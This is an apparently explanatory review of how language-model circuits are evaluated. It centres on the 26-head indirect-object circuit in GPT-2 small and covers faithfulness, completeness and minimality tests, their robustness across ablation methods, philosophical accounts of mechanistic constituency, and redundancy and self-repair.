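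- M adds 2 to whichever name has occurred only once, here "Mary".
- N adds 4 to both names when the sentence calls for a recipient.
- V always adds 3 to "buy".

The logits are then 6 for "Mary", 4 for "John" and 3 for "buy". Softmax gives "Mary" a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴ + e³), or about 0.84. Zero-ablating each component in turn has these effects:

| Component removed | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | Probability of a name | Probability of "Mary" |
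|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| M | 0 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| N | 2 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| V | 2 | 0.998 | 0.88 |

Only M affects the preference for "Mary" over "John". Only N determines whether a name is more likely than a verb, and without it "buy" becomes the most probable word. M, N and V all affect the exact probability of "Mary". V lowers it, which helps explain why it is 0.84 rather than higher. A circuit consisting of M alone would therefore be complete for the first contrast but incomplete for the other two.

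Kohár and Krickel's procedure does not give very definite results here. Many possible models would score "John" higher. M might add more to the repeated name, N might add more to "John", or some new component might do so. These models share only the fact that their components together add more to "John", which restates the behaviour to be explained. Kohár's 2018 version has the opposite weakness, because it requires only some replacement that would change the outcome. Replacing N with a component that adds 4 to "Mary" and 7 to "John" would change it, so N would count as an answer too.

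Both difficulties disappear if the alternatives are limited to what the same network does on other specified prompts. Suppose the comparison prompt ends "Mary gave a drink to". M now adds 2 to "John", while N and V are unchanged, so M is the only difference. If the comparison prompt instead ends "John wanted to", N adds nothing and "buy" becomes the top prediction, while M and V are unchanged, so N is the only difference. Activation patching already works this way, so choosing the corrupted prompt means choosing the contrast. Neither comparison will reveal V, because it is a standing condition.

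### Can anyone show that nothing is missing?

Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, writes that philosophers had described what a complete explanation includes but not how to show that an explanation is complete. He proposes using mathematical simulations to check whether the parts and properties described in an explanation are sufficient to produce the phenomenon. If the simulated mechanism fails to produce it, the description omits something or contains an error.

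Circuit researchers can run this test more directly by ablating the rest of the network and running only the circuit, which is how they measure faithfulness. But a circuit can pass and still be incomplete. In the invented model, M by itself produces logits of 2, 0 and 0, which give "Mary" a probability of 0.79 and names together 0.89. These are close to the full model's 0.84 and 0.96, so M appears to explain nearly all of the model's behaviour, even the choice between a name and a verb. Yet removing N from the full model makes "buy" the most likely output. Running M alone doesn't reveal this because it removes V as well, and N is needed mainly to overcome V. Sufficiency tests can therefore miss pairs of components that work against each other, so researchers also need to remove components from the full model.

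### Which inputs?

On the original prompt, a component that copies the first name in the sentence would produce "Mary", and so would one that copies the name that isn't repeated. If the first two names are swapped, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first component would produce "John" and the second would still produce "Mary". A circuit might therefore be complete for one prompt and useless for another that most people would regard as the same task.

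Craver argues that to characterise a phenomenon, researchers must know what prevents or modifies it, as well as what normally brings it about. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin stops a neuron's pulse by blocking its sodium channels, and an explanation of the pulse should account for that. Craver's requirement suggests which other prompts to include for the sentence about the drink. A researcher could make both names occur twice ("Mary and John gave a drink to"), which should remove the reason to prefer either. Adding a third name or a long clause before the gift would show what weakens the preference.

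Craver also includes conditions that never occur naturally, because two proposed mechanisms may predict the same behavior under normal conditions and differ only under unusual manipulation. Ablations create such conditions and can help researchers decide between two circuits, but a model's behavior with half its heads disabled need not be part of the phenomenon that a circuit was meant to explain. Researchers have to decide whether it is before counting a failure under ablation against the circuit.

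### Which grain?

Whether a circuit satisfies "all and only" also depends on the size of the parts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons in its MLP blocks. A circuit of whole heads might contain no irrelevant head, even if one of its heads both copies names and tracks punctuation. That circuit satisfies "only" if the parts are heads but not if they are features, because it includes punctuation tracking, which is irrelevant to the task.

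Using features instead of coarse components makes it easier to satisfy "only" but can make it harder to satisfy "all". Features usually come from an approximation of the MLP blocks, and a circuit made of them cannot include what the approximation misses. Neurons avoid the approximation, but a list of several thousand of them may be no easier to understand than the weights.

In biology, the corresponding question is how far down an explanation should go. The hippocampus clearly matters to spatial memory, but nobody thinks the explanation has to continue down to quarks. Kohár and Krickel propose stopping at "crucial points of intervention", where one can produce the intended phenomenon with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues add that the effort may depend on practical matters such as the available experimental tools.

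Looking for the intervention that takes the least effort is a reasonable way to control a network, but a poor way to learn how it works. Makelov and colleagues switched most of GPT-2 small's answers by patching only one direction in the residual stream. But the direction alone doesn't show which heads wrote the information there or how they identified the repeated name, so finding that out requires studying the heads.

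A checkable claim of completeness would therefore have to be something like this: these are the only attention heads in GPT-2 small relevant to why "Mary" gets a higher logit than "John" on prompts of this form, with the names in either order, compared with the same prompts when Mary gives the drink. Finding another head that helps to tell Mary from John would refute this claim, but finding a neuron that makes verbs less likely would not.

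## How published circuits score on faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced one of GPT-2 small's behaviours to a circuit of 26 attention heads. They tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and many researchers have since reused or adapted these tests. The circuit did fairly well on faithfulness and minimality but failed the hardest version of the completeness test.

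### The task and the search

The task is indirect object identification. A prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" mentions one name twice, and the model should continue with the other. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates, with the names in either order. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, but it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. They set out to explain how the model ranks the two names, which is narrower than explaining how it predicts the right name over every other possible next word.

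For comparison, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name repeats in these ABC prompts, so there is no single correct answer.

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the logits using path patching. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on the matching ABC prompt, then averaged the resulting change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from 0), 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They then found four earlier heads that feed the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and continued back towards the input.

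| Group | Heads | Proposed role | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" preceded it | On random tokens, they attend to the previous token more than any other heads do |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", record where the first one was | On repeated random tokens, 0.1 and 3.0 are among the three heads that attend most to the earlier copy |
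| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Record the same position with the help of the previous-token heads | 5.5 and 6.9 are among the top five heads for induction on random tokens |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this information to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" | Patching them makes the name movers attend more to "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it | Their weights copy a name over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head |
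| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits | Their weights suppress a name 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to supply the name when the name movers are ablated | Their direct effect on the logits grows after that ablation |

Wang and colleagues calculated the copying figures from the weights. They worked out which logits a head would raise if it attended only to one name, and counted how often that name was among the top five.

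The best evidence concerns the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. To separate the signals, they patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences and measured the logit difference between the original right and wrong names:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Swapped position signal |
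|---|---|---|
| Original repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the prompt | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Position matters more than identity. If *p* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 going down the rows, then 2.31*p* + 0.99*t* fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the baseline. When both signals are reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary".

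The account also correctly predicted behavior on new inputs. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the mention of the gift, and GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%).

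Wang and colleagues explain other parts of the circuit less fully. Its induction heads produce a position signal, unlike those in the simple induction circuit, and the paper does not work out how. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks intact while testing the circuit, although ablating every block after the first lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1.

### The three tests and a small example

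Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the model runs with every head outside the circuit C ablated, and let F(M) be that of the full model M. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, with averages from ABC prompts of the same template. The three tests are:

1. **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
2. **Completeness:** for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where C∖K means C without K.
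3. **Minimality:** for every part v of C, there should be some subset K of C∖{v} for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the tests with two identical circuits, either of which can perform the task alone. In a numerical extension of their example, components P and Q can each find the right name, and the logit difference rises by 4 if at least one of them works. A third component, U, always adds 2 to the difference and a fourth, W, always subtracts 2, so the full model's logit difference is 4.

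| Proposed circuit C | Parts removed, K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| P | P | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| P and Q | None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| P and Q | P | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| P and Q | Q | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| P and Q | P and Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit containing only P is perfectly faithful, but removing P from both the circuit and the model shows that something else in the model can do its job. The circuit of P and Q is also faithful, gets a perfect completeness score, and passes the minimality test, because removing P makes a difference of 4 once Q is gone. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter version of minimality, in which removing any single part must make the circuit match the model less well. Under that version, P and Q each count as superfluous, even though the model needs one of them.

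### How the 26 heads scored

The 26-head circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of 3.56. A 13-head circuit that leaves out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and three less clear-cut heads comes within 0.1 of the full model. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour the smaller circuit, even though it is less complete.

When Wang and colleagues tested completeness with random subsets K and whole groups of heads, they found large gaps for the small circuit but only small ones for the full circuit. They then built K one head at a time, choosing each head to make the gap as large as possible, and the two circuits did about equally badly. This search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. One such subset contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues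 could not interpret these mixtures, so they knew the circuit was incomplete but could not identify what was missing.

This failure counts for more than the earlier passes because the test requires agreement for every subset of the 26 heads. A single subset without agreement refutes the claim, and there are about 67 million subsets, too many to try them all.

Minimality is much easier to satisfy, since each head needs only one suitable K. For S-inhibition head 8.10, K is the other three heads in its group, and removing 8.10 as well lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the best reported K gives a drop from 0.45 to 0.41, which is about 1% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues count this as a pass. The test also counts changes in either direction. With the other two name movers already removed, removing 9.6 raises the difference from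 1.91 to 2.11, which is odd for a head that is supposed to supply the right answer.

### What a perfect completeness score would leave open

A circuit can score perfectly on completeness without being a complete explanation. In the invented model, the circuit of P and Q gets a perfect score but omits U and W, even though removing U from the full model would halve the logit difference. The test never removes U, because K contains only parts of the proposed circuit, and the contributions of U and W cancel whenever both are present. Opposing components like these are realistic, since GPT-2 small has both name movers and negative name movers.

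A simple additional test would be to ablate each component outside the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact. For the 26-head circuit, this means testing 118 more heads. The test would detect U and W, but not a pair of outside components that can replace each other.

The score can also be too strict. An ablated model may use heads that contribute little or nothing when the model is intact, so a large gap counts against the circuit only if the phenomenon being explained includes the model's behavior under ablation.

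The score also doesn't cover everything an explanation should contain. Mean ablation on ABC prompts preserves whatever those prompts share with the originals, including the fact that a name should come next. Even a perfect score would therefore concern only the contrast between "Mary" and "John", not why the model predicts a name at all. The MLP blocks are never ablated, so the score can't show whether any of them belong to the mechanism. The score also compares only outputs, so it would be the same if Wang and colleagues had listed the right heads but got all their roles wrong.

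### Which heads pass the matched interlevel experiments?

Wang and colleagues' experiments cover much of the philosophers' criterion, although they did not use it. Path patching tests CR1i because it blocks a head's usual signal along one route while the prompt stays the same. A successful patch is also evidence about CR2\*. If a head had the same output on the original and ABC prompts, swapping the two outputs would change nothing, so any effect shows that the head's state depends on the prompt.

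CR1e requires the experimenter to drive a component without the usual input and still get the behaviour. Patching the four S-inhibition heads meets this requirement. When their outputs from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink are inserted into the prompt in which John gives it, the model prefers "John" by 3.16. The input that normally makes "John" the answer is absent, but the patch gives the heads the outputs that input would have produced.

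| Group | CR1i (suppress) | CR1e (drive) | CR2\* (record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Met, through the induction heads | Not tried | Met |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Met, through the S-inhibition heads | Probably met, as one group | Met |
| S-inhibition heads | Met, through the name movers | Met, for all four together | Met |
| Name movers | Met, on the direct route to the logits | Not tried | Met |
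| Negative name movers | Met: the preference grows | Not tried, and could not be met | Met |
| Backup name movers | Shown only after other heads are gone | Not tried | Not compared across prompts |

Patching a changed position signal into the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. If that means 88% of the fall from 3.55 to −0.99, the effect is just large enough to reverse the preference.

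Matching holds for the path patches and the altered-sentence patches, because their replacement values come from real prompts with the same structure. It is doubtful for the knockouts used to measure faithfulness, completeness and minimality, because they replace a head's output with an average that the head may never produce. It fails for the backup heads' special role, which appears only in a damaged model.

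On this evidence, only the S-inhibition heads clearly meet all the conditions, and only as a group. The name movers would probably pass if someone patched their outputs between sentences with different answers. The negative name movers can't meet CR1e, because stimulating them works against the behaviour, so the criterion can never count them as part of the mechanism. Yet they help to explain why the logit difference is 3.56 and not higher. If the phenomenon is the size of the preference, CR1e is the wrong requirement for parts that oppose it.

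### The same circuit under other ablations

The figure of 87% belongs to one way of measuring. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then varied the method while keeping the 26-head circuit fixed:

- Ablating arrows instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the median rose well above 100%, which means that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
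- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only outside the specified positions.
- Scores rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts used to compute the averages, and depended on which name came first.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gives higher scores on real data. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent. An average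 near 100% may therefore hide large errors in both directions.

Scores for two other published circuits, one for Python docstrings and one for recalling which sport an athlete plays, also depended on how the circuits were tested. For sports, resample ablation reduced the share of correct answers to zero, whereas ablating the whole model with averages would leave it at about a third, the rate for guessing among three sports. The resampled values always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing information. Miller and colleagues add that the original work was meant to locate factual recall and was not presented as a full circuit.

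Miller and colleagues' most instructive case is a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known, because a compiler called Tracr produced its weights from a short program. The program computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One connection in the model carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs to the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary. Earlier work had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, which lowered the scores of three discovery algorithms that use or approximate resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match that ablation, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

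They conclude that nobody can define the best circuit for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation and the measure. This is right if a circuit is whatever scores best on a test. On the philosophers' view, the choice of ablation determines which contrast is tested, and whether a part belongs to the mechanism for that contrast is a separate fact. The position arrow is a standing condition, like C in the earlier toy network. The model can't compute the answer without it, but it doesn't explain why different inputs give different answers.

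Some results are more robust. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model learn off-by-one addition (1 + 1 = 3) from examples. Ablating these heads in three different ways reduced accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary sums to 100%.

### Six circuits against stricter standards

A faithfulness score means little without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) provides comparisons through statistical tests, which it applies to six circuits. Two were hard-coded with Tracr. The others were the 26-head circuit, an induction circuit, the docstring circuit and a GPT-2 circuit that completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

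Their three strict tests are:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
- **Independence:** with the circuit knocked out, the remaining model's score should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any arrow should matter more than removing a useless one. To estimate the effect of useless arrows, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed arrows from those.

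| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the main results list the circuit as passing, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its arrows matter significantly more than random ones.

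The indirect-object circuit came closest to equivalence among the discovered circuits, but it outperformed the model on only 24% of prompts, and the test requires 40% to 60%. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its arrows, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads instead of arrows and needed only one favourable K for each head.

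The independence test is harder to interpret. A circuit passes if the test detects no dependence, which may only mean that the sample was too small. Shi and colleagues did not study how often this happens. A circuit can also fail when little of the mechanism lies outside it, because even a slight dependence can be statistically significant.

They also compared the circuits with random ones. The docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, and the two GPT-2 circuits beat random ones containing 90%. So none of the four is an arbitrary piece of the network. But knocking out the indirect-object circuit under resample ablation did more damage than knocking out the whole model, so the drop in performance alone can mislead an experimenter about how much of the mechanism a circuit contains.

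### Unusual inputs

A circuit claim usually covers a type of prompt, so individual failures matter even when the average is good. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which three circuits diverge most from the full model. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's and the full model's next-word probabilities, which is 0 when the two match and grows as the circuit gives low probability to words the model favours. They tried a million pairs of prompts, using the second prompt in each pair to supply the replacement values. They first paired prompts freely, then paired only prompts that were identical except for the relevant names or numbers.

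| Circuit | Free pairs: average | Free pairs: worst | Matched pairs: average | Matched pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The free pairs are a questionable test of the indirect-object circuit. In one of the worst cases, the model predicts "Tiffany" but the circuit predicts "them", so the circuit fails to predict a name. Wang and colleagues claimed only to explain the preference between two names, and the circuit might still rank "Tiffany" above the repeated name. In defense of free pairing, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that the proposed algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object, but replacing them also disrupts whatever prepares the model to predict a name.

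The matched pairs are more damaging to the circuit. On a prompt about Stephen and Jacob that ends "Jacob gave a necklace to", the model predicts "Stephen" while the circuit predicts "Jacob" by a wide margin, reversing the preference it is meant to explain. In the free-pair analysis, the circuit did especially badly on prompts with a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They did not identify any such parts, and their prompts included only eight objects, so the pattern may not extend beyond those words.

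The later-year circuit held up well under the adversarial search. Even in its ten worst cases with matched pairs, its top predictions were all permissible years. But it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, which suggests that those tests mostly penalize small, widespread differences, while the adversarial search finds rare, large ones.

### Benchmarks and newer circuits

By 2025 researchers had begun to standardise the comparisons. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that scores circuit-discovery methods on four tasks in models of up to 8 billion parameters. It rescales faithfulness so that 0 corresponds to a model with everything ablated and 1 to the full model:

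f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the empty circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that people had used faithfulness for two goals, finding parts that help performance and finding parts that affect it in any way. They therefore compute two scores from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's arrows to all of them. The first score is the area under the curve of f, which is larger when circuits outperform the model. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which grows with any departure from the model, so 0 is best. The second score fits mechanistic explanation better, because a method can raise the first by leaving out negative name movers.

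On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits score 0.75 on the second measure, where lower is better. Edge attribution patching scores 0.03 when it uses values from another prompt and 0.29 when it uses averages. The benchmark also ablates with values from another prompt, so circuits do best when the test resembles the search, much as Miller and colleagues found. Measuring each edge's effect exactly scores 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on the newer Qwen-2.5, where attribution patching, a faster approximation, scores 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few prompts for the slow exact method, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges are removed together.

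These scores depend little on small circuits, because the area, as defined, gives half its weight to circuits with more than half of the model's arrows and only 1% to circuits with fewer than 1% of them. A method could therefore find poor small circuits and still score close to 0. The benchmark also has no counterpart to the completeness test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark.

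Some recent papers do report completeness, but define it differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) removes the whole circuit and applies the formula above to what remains, so a complete circuit scores 0. This is the original test with a single subset, K = C. The test correctly rejects P alone in the invented model, because Q can still produce the full logit difference, but it also gives a perfect score to P and Q without U and W.

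It is easy to score well on this version because removing part of a network can break a behaviour even if that part explains it poorly. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that what remained after removing a circuit was uniformly unfaithful, whichever discovery method had produced the circuit, although the circuits differed in quality. The test is more informative when a circuit fails. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in a model designed to be easy to interpret. Fourteen reached at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word, but removing the circuit cut that probability by at least four fifths in only 11 cases, which suggests that some of the others had redundant pathways.

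Adding heads to a circuit can make it outperform the intact model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a circuit for learning labels from examples in the prompt. With 79 heads, it kept about 60% of the intact model's margin in favour of the right label. With an expanded set of 189 heads, the margin was 0.89 above the intact model's 0.55 on one kind of label and 1.26 above its 1.14 on the other, while a random set of heads fell well short of the intact model. The paper calls the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. That is reasonable for an account of which heads can produce the right label, but an explanation of the intact model's margins would also have to include whatever lowers them.

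## Redundancy: components whose removal changes nothing

Most tests of a circuit remove something and look for a change, so they can miss a part of the mechanism if another part takes over its work. Craver and colleagues give the example of the kidneys, which keep the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood steady. Either kidney can do this alone, but normally both work at once, an arrangement they call active redundancy. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the concentration stays the same unless something puts the system under heavy strain, even though the removed kidney had been working.

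Interpretability researchers use the word "backup" for two kinds of redundant component. One kind contributes to the behaviour of the undamaged circuit, as each kidney does in a healthy body. The other, like a spare tyre, contributes only after another component fails.

### Twins and spares in the toy network

Two variants of the earlier toy network show the difference. In the original, A copied the input x, C was always 1, and the output y was on only if A and C were both on. One variant adds a twin, T, and the other adds a spare, E:

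- **Twin:** A = x, T = x, y = (A OR T) AND C
- **Spare:** A = x, E = x AND NOT A, y = (A OR E) AND C

Without damage, both networks turn y on whenever x is on. E never comes on, because A is always on when E might be needed.

| Experiment | A, in either network | T | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the component with x on | y stays on | y stays on | y stays on |
| Drive the component with x off | y comes on | y comes on | y comes on |
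| Switch x on and record the component | Comes on | Comes on | Stays off |
| Suppress the component and A together, with x on | – | y goes off | y goes off |
| Suppress A with x on, but freeze the component at its normal value | – | y stays on | y goes off |

Experiments on component A alone can't show whether a second component is a twin, which does the same work in the undamaged network, or a spare, which takes over only when A is removed. Removing both components together (joint ablation) reveals the redundancy but doesn't distinguish the two cases either. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to record the second component in the undamaged network, or freeze it at its normal value while removing A.

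### Is a backup part of the mechanism?

Under Craver's 2007 criterion, both twins are relevant, because either bottom-up experiment is enough and driving A or T turns y on. The criterion doesn't settle whether E is relevant, because switching x on never changes E. Matched interlevel experiments also require suppression to work, so they don't settle whether A, T or E is relevant. Craver and colleagues still count each kidney as part of the mechanism, because it lies causally between input and output.

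Baumgartner and Casini reply that blocking the other route, as in their three-context example, can deal with the case of the kidneys. In the twin network, holding T at 0 and switching x on still turns y on, so influence can pass through A. But E passes this test too, because holding A at 0 and switching x on turns on both E and y. Holding A at 0 is the damage that E responds to, so the result doesn't show that E does anything in the undamaged network.

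Jens Harbecke (2010) and Mark Couch (2011) proposed a different kind of theory, based on J. L. Mackie's INUS conditions. An INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. As Craver and colleagues summarise the proposal, a component is a necessary part of some collection of parts that together suffice to produce the phenomenon. In the twin network, A and C together suffice for y, and so do T and C. Neither pair suffices without its first member, so A and T both count as components, even though y still occurs if only one of them is removed. Craver and colleagues find this promising for redundant mechanisms, but think its fit with their own account of particular events still needs to be worked out.

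If "suffice" in the regularity account means only that y is on whenever the collection is, then B from the original toy network qualifies, because it copies x and so is on whenever y is. Researchers therefore have to test sufficiency by setting the parts directly while x is off. E is a harder problem, because E and C also suffice for y when an experimenter sets them, so the account would make E a constituent of a behaviour to which it contributes nothing unless something breaks. One could amend the account to count only collections whose members are all active in the run to be explained, which would keep T and exclude E.

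Baumgartner and Casini's No De-Coupling theory also includes both kidneys, because each belongs to some smallest set of parts that shares all the phenomenon's causes, though possibly not to the same set. They do not discuss spares, and whether their theory includes E depends on which interventions count as causes. In the undamaged network, anything that stops y from responding to x also changes A or C (leaving aside the gate that combines the signals), so E is superfluous. But if A is already held at 0, holding E at 0 as well stops the signal without changing A or C, so E has to join the set. The theory requires the coupling to survive every further cause added, so on a literal reading E belongs.

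It seems better to decide, when specifying the phenomenon, whether E is part of its mechanism. E is not part of it if the phenomenon is what the undamaged network does, but is indispensable if the phenomenon is that y follows x even when A fails.

### Self-repair in language models

In interpretability, self-repair means that later components make up for some of what an ablation removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original top answer.

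When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in the middle of a Chinchilla language model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer contributing more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowering it less. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup behaviour comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

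McGrath and colleagues ask whether to attribute the answer to the layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the layers that compensate when that layer is ablated. An explanation of the intact model's answer should credit the compensating layers only with what they contributed before the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. Their main experiment used a million tokens of the training data of Pythia-1B, and they repeated it on other models. They compared a head's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with what happened to that logit after resample ablation:

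self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied so much between tokens that ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

Rushing and Nanda find the incompleteness somewhat reassuring. Circuit researchers mainly need to know whether a head matters, and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of a head's importance may not change which ones they pick. This reasoning doesn't apply to a perfect twin or a spare, because removing either one alone has no effect.

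### Repair without a backup

Some self-repair comes from normalization rather than from a backup component. Just before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. A head with a large direct effect tends to write in a direction the stream already points in, so removing the head shrinks the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda tested this on the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

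They put the contribution of normalisation at around 30%, but use this figure for two different quantities. In their measurements, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's *direct effect* on average. In their discussion, it explains up to about 30% of the *self-repair*. For the head in the example above, the first would be 0.15, or half of the repair, while the second would be at most 0.09. They also capped the percentage for each token between 0 and 100 and describe the result as a rough indication, so relying on either figure would be a mistake.

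Other repair comes from components that counteract the removed one. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of such neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the last MLP block, though the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. A neuron like this differs from both a twin and a spare because it is active in the intact model and removing it alone raises the logit. An ordinary ablation can therefore find it.

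The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit are of this kind. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on that task to them. When the name movers are removed, these heads attend less to the correct name and so suppress it less. The backup name movers instead attend more to the name and copy it.

### Are the backup name movers twins or spares?

The backup name movers contribute even in the intact model, although Wang and colleagues gave them a role only after ablation of the regular name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the eight backup heads together directly added 0.57 to the margin between the right and wrong names in the intact model. Removing the three regular name movers raised that contribution to 1.68, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times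 as much damage as the total from ablating each head individually.

Gong and colleagues also ran the freezing experiment, removing the name movers while holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact run. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57 (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Freezing pure twins would have caused no further loss, and pure spares would have contributed nothing before the removal. As a group, the backup heads therefore contribute to the margin in the intact model and contribute more after the name movers are removed. The group figures don't show whether each head does both, or whether some are twins and others are spares.

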